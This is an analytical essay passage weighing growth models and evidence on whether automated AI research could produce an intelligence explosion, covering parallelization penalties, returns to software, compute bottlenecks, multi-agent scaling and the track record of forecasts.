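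Even ten billion times as many trials would be few compared with the number of candidates in many searches. Ten billion is about 2^33, so exhaustive search could handle keys only 33 bits longer. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives an example from AI research. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if every parameter could only be 0 or 1. Storing them all with today's technology would take a device so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. In such searches, extra copies therefore help only after a good proposer has narrowed the candidates.

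Fast, reliable checking exists in parts of mathematics and programming, where Lean or a set of tests can check a candidate solution in seconds or hours. People who expect such checking to spread can point out that AI also helps write tests and build simulators. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most other tasks the only reliable check is slow use in the real world. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench. Some of the information a checker would need also doesn't exist yet. For example, customers reveal what they want by buying or not buying, so an AI system in an isolated data centre can't learn this by simulating them.

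Reed's argument is strongest for business and politics and weaker for AI research, where a company can train a model and measure many of the results. How much this difference matters depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Reed had seen no compelling evidence of such carryover by May 2026, but that isn't evidence that it can't happen.

The best argument for the last premise, that the largest searcher gains a lasting lead, is that leads may compound. If AI improves AI, a small lead in research ability can produce a larger one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that this could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. However, the known leads of 2026 were short, and once a group publishes a solution, anyone can confirm and use it. Researchers use growth models of AI research to study when a lead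 would compound.

### The exponent on parallel work

Most of these models start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × L^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI algorithms, L is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cap λ at 1 and call any shortfall below 1 a parallelization penalty.

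Trammell explains why λ is usually below 1. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. But when the work consists of independent trials on a pass-or-fail problem, a hundred times as many machines find the answer a hundred times sooner, so λ is 1.

Suppose the number of researchers and everything they work with rises a thousandfold. If λ is 0.8, progress becomes 1,000^0.8 ≈ 251 times as fast, and a year's progress takes about a day and a half. If λ is 0.4, it becomes 1,000^0.4 ≈ 16 times as fast, and a year's progress takes about 23 days.

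Historical growth rates can't settle which exponent is right. When L and A both grow steadily, A^(1−φ) has to keep pace with L^λ, so each doubling of research effort brings

r = λ/(1 − φ)

doublings of A. An exponent λ of 0.8 with φ at 0.6 gives r = 2, and so does λ of 0.4 with φ at 0.8. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about the past and still differ sixteenfold about the first effect of a thousand times more researchers.

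### Can software progress feed on itself?

Forethought uses r to ask what happens once AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

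Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. In that case the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under three months, so some limit outside the formula would have to stop the acceleration.

Whether a lead compounds depends on r. With the same numbers, a rival exactly one month behind would have software half as good as the leader's at the end of the first month. A month later, the leader's software would be about four times as good as the rival's if r is 3, but only about 1.7 times as good if r is 0.7.

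Forethought draws on estimates of r from several fields of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

For current AI software as a whole, it puts r at about 1 to 4. This range allows up to a factor of two for improvements that add to the gains from better training, such as tools built around a model, and up to another factor of two for new capabilities. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, while AI researchers would have a fixed stock of chips.

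The conclusion depends heavily on the two allowances, which are judgements rather than measurements. Without them, halving the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 gives 0.7, which would mean progress slows down. Forethought thinks progress is "at least decently likely" to accelerate but isn't confident either way.

Its forecast, however, assumes surprisingly modest gains from parallel work. The guess is that automated researchers would at first cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two, making progress three to six times as fast. If the research effort had grown a thousandfold, that would imply a λ of only about 0.2.

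### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace L in the equation with a combination of labour and computing power for research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, the gains from more thinking alone soon reach a limit.

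The table shows how much faster progress becomes when research labour rises a thousandfold. It assumes, for illustration, that labour and computing have equal weight.

| Computing power for research | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Also rises a thousandfold | 251 times | 16 times |
| Fixed, σ = 2.58 | 104 times | 10 times |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 16 times | 4 times |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

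Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew enormously. If researchers need experiments at close to the size of those models, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Counting such experiments instead of raw computing gives a σ of −0.10, practically zero. With a σ of 2.58, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, but with a σ near zero, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

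The data are too weak to show which of these results is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

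The disagreement is partly about whether small experiments are enough. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that any given experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that better algorithms make the largest models more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same.

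Better judgement could also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on "research taste", which includes knowing which experiments are worth running. It then feeds the measurements into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The share of simulations in which improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. This result relies on an assumption about unmeasured parts of research taste, but it shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the quality of the proposer.

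In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the effect has been growing. *TasteVal* objects that their model includes only how much research work an AI system does per unit of computing and leaves out the gain from better experiments.

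Outside AI research, the missing input is often laboratory work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar equation for all technology, with σ equal to 1 and a weight of 0.7 on thinking, taken from labour's share of research spending. With λ at 0.8, a thousandfold rise in thinking would make progress 48 times as fast with the same laboratories. But under an equation of this form, enough thinking would produce any speed of progress from the same equipment, which can't be right where a single test takes a year.

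### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell objects to the whole family of models because they all allow progress to be arbitrarily fast if research inputs are large enough. He asks the reader to imagine engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

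He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide work and combine the results. The useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology lets a project use. If a project can use at most 10,000 agents, running ten million adds nothing until that limit rises.

What happens after AI research becomes automatic depends on how fast the limit rises:

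- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it never matters, and the older models are right.
- If it rises faster than technology as a whole but more slowly than the number of researchers, progress still accelerates without end, but takes longer to do so.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

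AIs working as researchers could raise the limit a great deal at first, because a new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew, while a new employee needs months of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies of a brilliant researcher may achieve less than two brilliant researchers who disagree. Raising the limit further is also a research problem, which itself requires tests and involves delays.

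A strict cut-off is a simplification, since in practice returns probably fade gradually. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how fast the limit rises. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so there is little past evidence of how fast the limit rises. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, incomplete.

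### Do more agents bring speed or intelligence?

Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly make AI faster and do much less to help it solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. He extrapolates these trends to a billion agents and projects gains far below what forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume.

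One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If more tokens were the only cause of the extra experiments, the exponent would be about 0.1. But the figure doesn't measure λ, because a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and the tokens may have improved the experiments or gone into other work. OpenAI's models also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.6-fold rise came from running them more.

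Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, supports Naam with a more controlled comparison. Six multi-agent systems and a single agent used the same model, GPT-4.1, on ten sets of reasoning, programming and tool-use tasks. At most one of the six did better than the single agent, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower and cost more. But GPT-4.1 is an old model, and systems built around it may not show what current agents can do together.

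The experiments by Park and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their teams reliably finished a game that no single agent finished. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run may also be a counterexample, but nobody has shown that it needed 10,000 agents. The evidence so far suggests that the benefit of adding agents depends on whether they can recognise and share partial progress. Naam's extrapolation is much weaker than his reading of the existing experiments, because curves from small teams, whatever their shape, are very weak evidence of how a billion agents would perform. He agrees that he will have to revise his conclusion as data arrive.

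Tight deadlines also make Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence less important. Finding an answer in a month instead of ten years can decide a war or a commercial race, even if a slower group would have found the same answer.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the piece on his blog, isn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. Naam had addressed that improvement in an earlier post, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, where he doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself to superintelligence. He tentatively estimated that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, since 9% is more than half of the required 15%. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but the gap between them shows how rough they are.

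### Routes to superintelligence

More trials are only one way in which AI might advance. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean AI more capable than large organisations of people:

- Developers train larger models with more computing power and data.
- Researchers discover fundamentally different methods.
- Many AI agents work together as organisations or markets.
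- AI systems improve the next generation of AI systems.

The third route relies most directly on the number of systems. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person. But they leave open whether copies of one model can gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

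They also list obstacles, including a shortage of data, rising costs, deliberate slowdowns by governments or companies, and the difficulty of judging the work of systems that surpass people. The last obstacle concerns the premise that results are easy to check. If developers can't measure whether a new system is better, self-improvement may stall or go wrong.

Another obstacle is that research tends to get harder. Keeping computer chips improving at a steady rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think AI could offset this, because a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work. This assumes that 18 copies of one model contribute as much as 18 different people. Trammell's point about shared mistakes gives reason to doubt that assumption.

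*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* offers a way to compare fields by the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research. It doesn't try to identify which obstacles will matter most. Suppose people still have to do 10% of the work and AI can't proceed without it. By Amdahl's law, no number of AI researchers can then make the project more than ten times as fast. That limit will rise only if AI can do more kinds of task.

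*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into a growth model. Greater "efficiency" lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater "capability" shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Either can hold back growth if it improves too slowly. The model is one of the few that distinguish between having more researchers and having better ones, although it leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training.

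### The track record of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, and only company leaders were too optimistic, though slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that figure by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but they had reached 94% by September.

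This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it doesn't show what caused the progress. The best clue to the cause comes from FrontierMath. If Epoch AI was right that repeated runs would never take GPT-5 past 50%, much of the rise to 94% must have come from better models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published another measure of progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

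A time horizon is based on the chance of success per attempt, so its growth mostly reflects better models rather than more attempts. Some of the growth may still come from more trials, because an agent can test many versions of a program within a single attempt.

METR's figures allow a rough comparison between better models and more trials. Suppose a model's chance of success halves with every extra 27 hours of task length, attempts are independent, and an exact checker picks out any success. With a thousand attempts per task, at least one would succeed half the time on tasks of about 280 hours. At METR's rate of improvement, a newer model would match that in a single attempt about a year later. A million attempts would raise the length to about 550 hours, which newer models would reach in a single attempt less than four months after reaching 280.

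On these assumptions, a thousandfold increase in attempts gives about a year's lead, and another thousandfold increase adds less than four months. A year's lead could still be decisive in some races. The true figures could be quite different, because repetition won't help with tasks that need knowledge a model lacks, and agents that share results might gain more than independent ones.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap can widen even while performance on both kinds of task improves.

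A widening gap would support the premise that easy checking matters. It wouldn't show whether the advantage comes from trials during training or during use, because an exact checker helps with both. Reinforcement learning uses millions of checked attempts to improve a model, which then needs fewer attempts on new problems. Forecasters who treat "more trials" and "better models" as rival explanations may therefore be describing two stages of the same process.

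Trammell suggests an experiment that would separate them more clearly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show at what size extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. By repeating the experiment with an older and a newer model, researchers could also see how many extra copies of the older model it takes to match the newer one.
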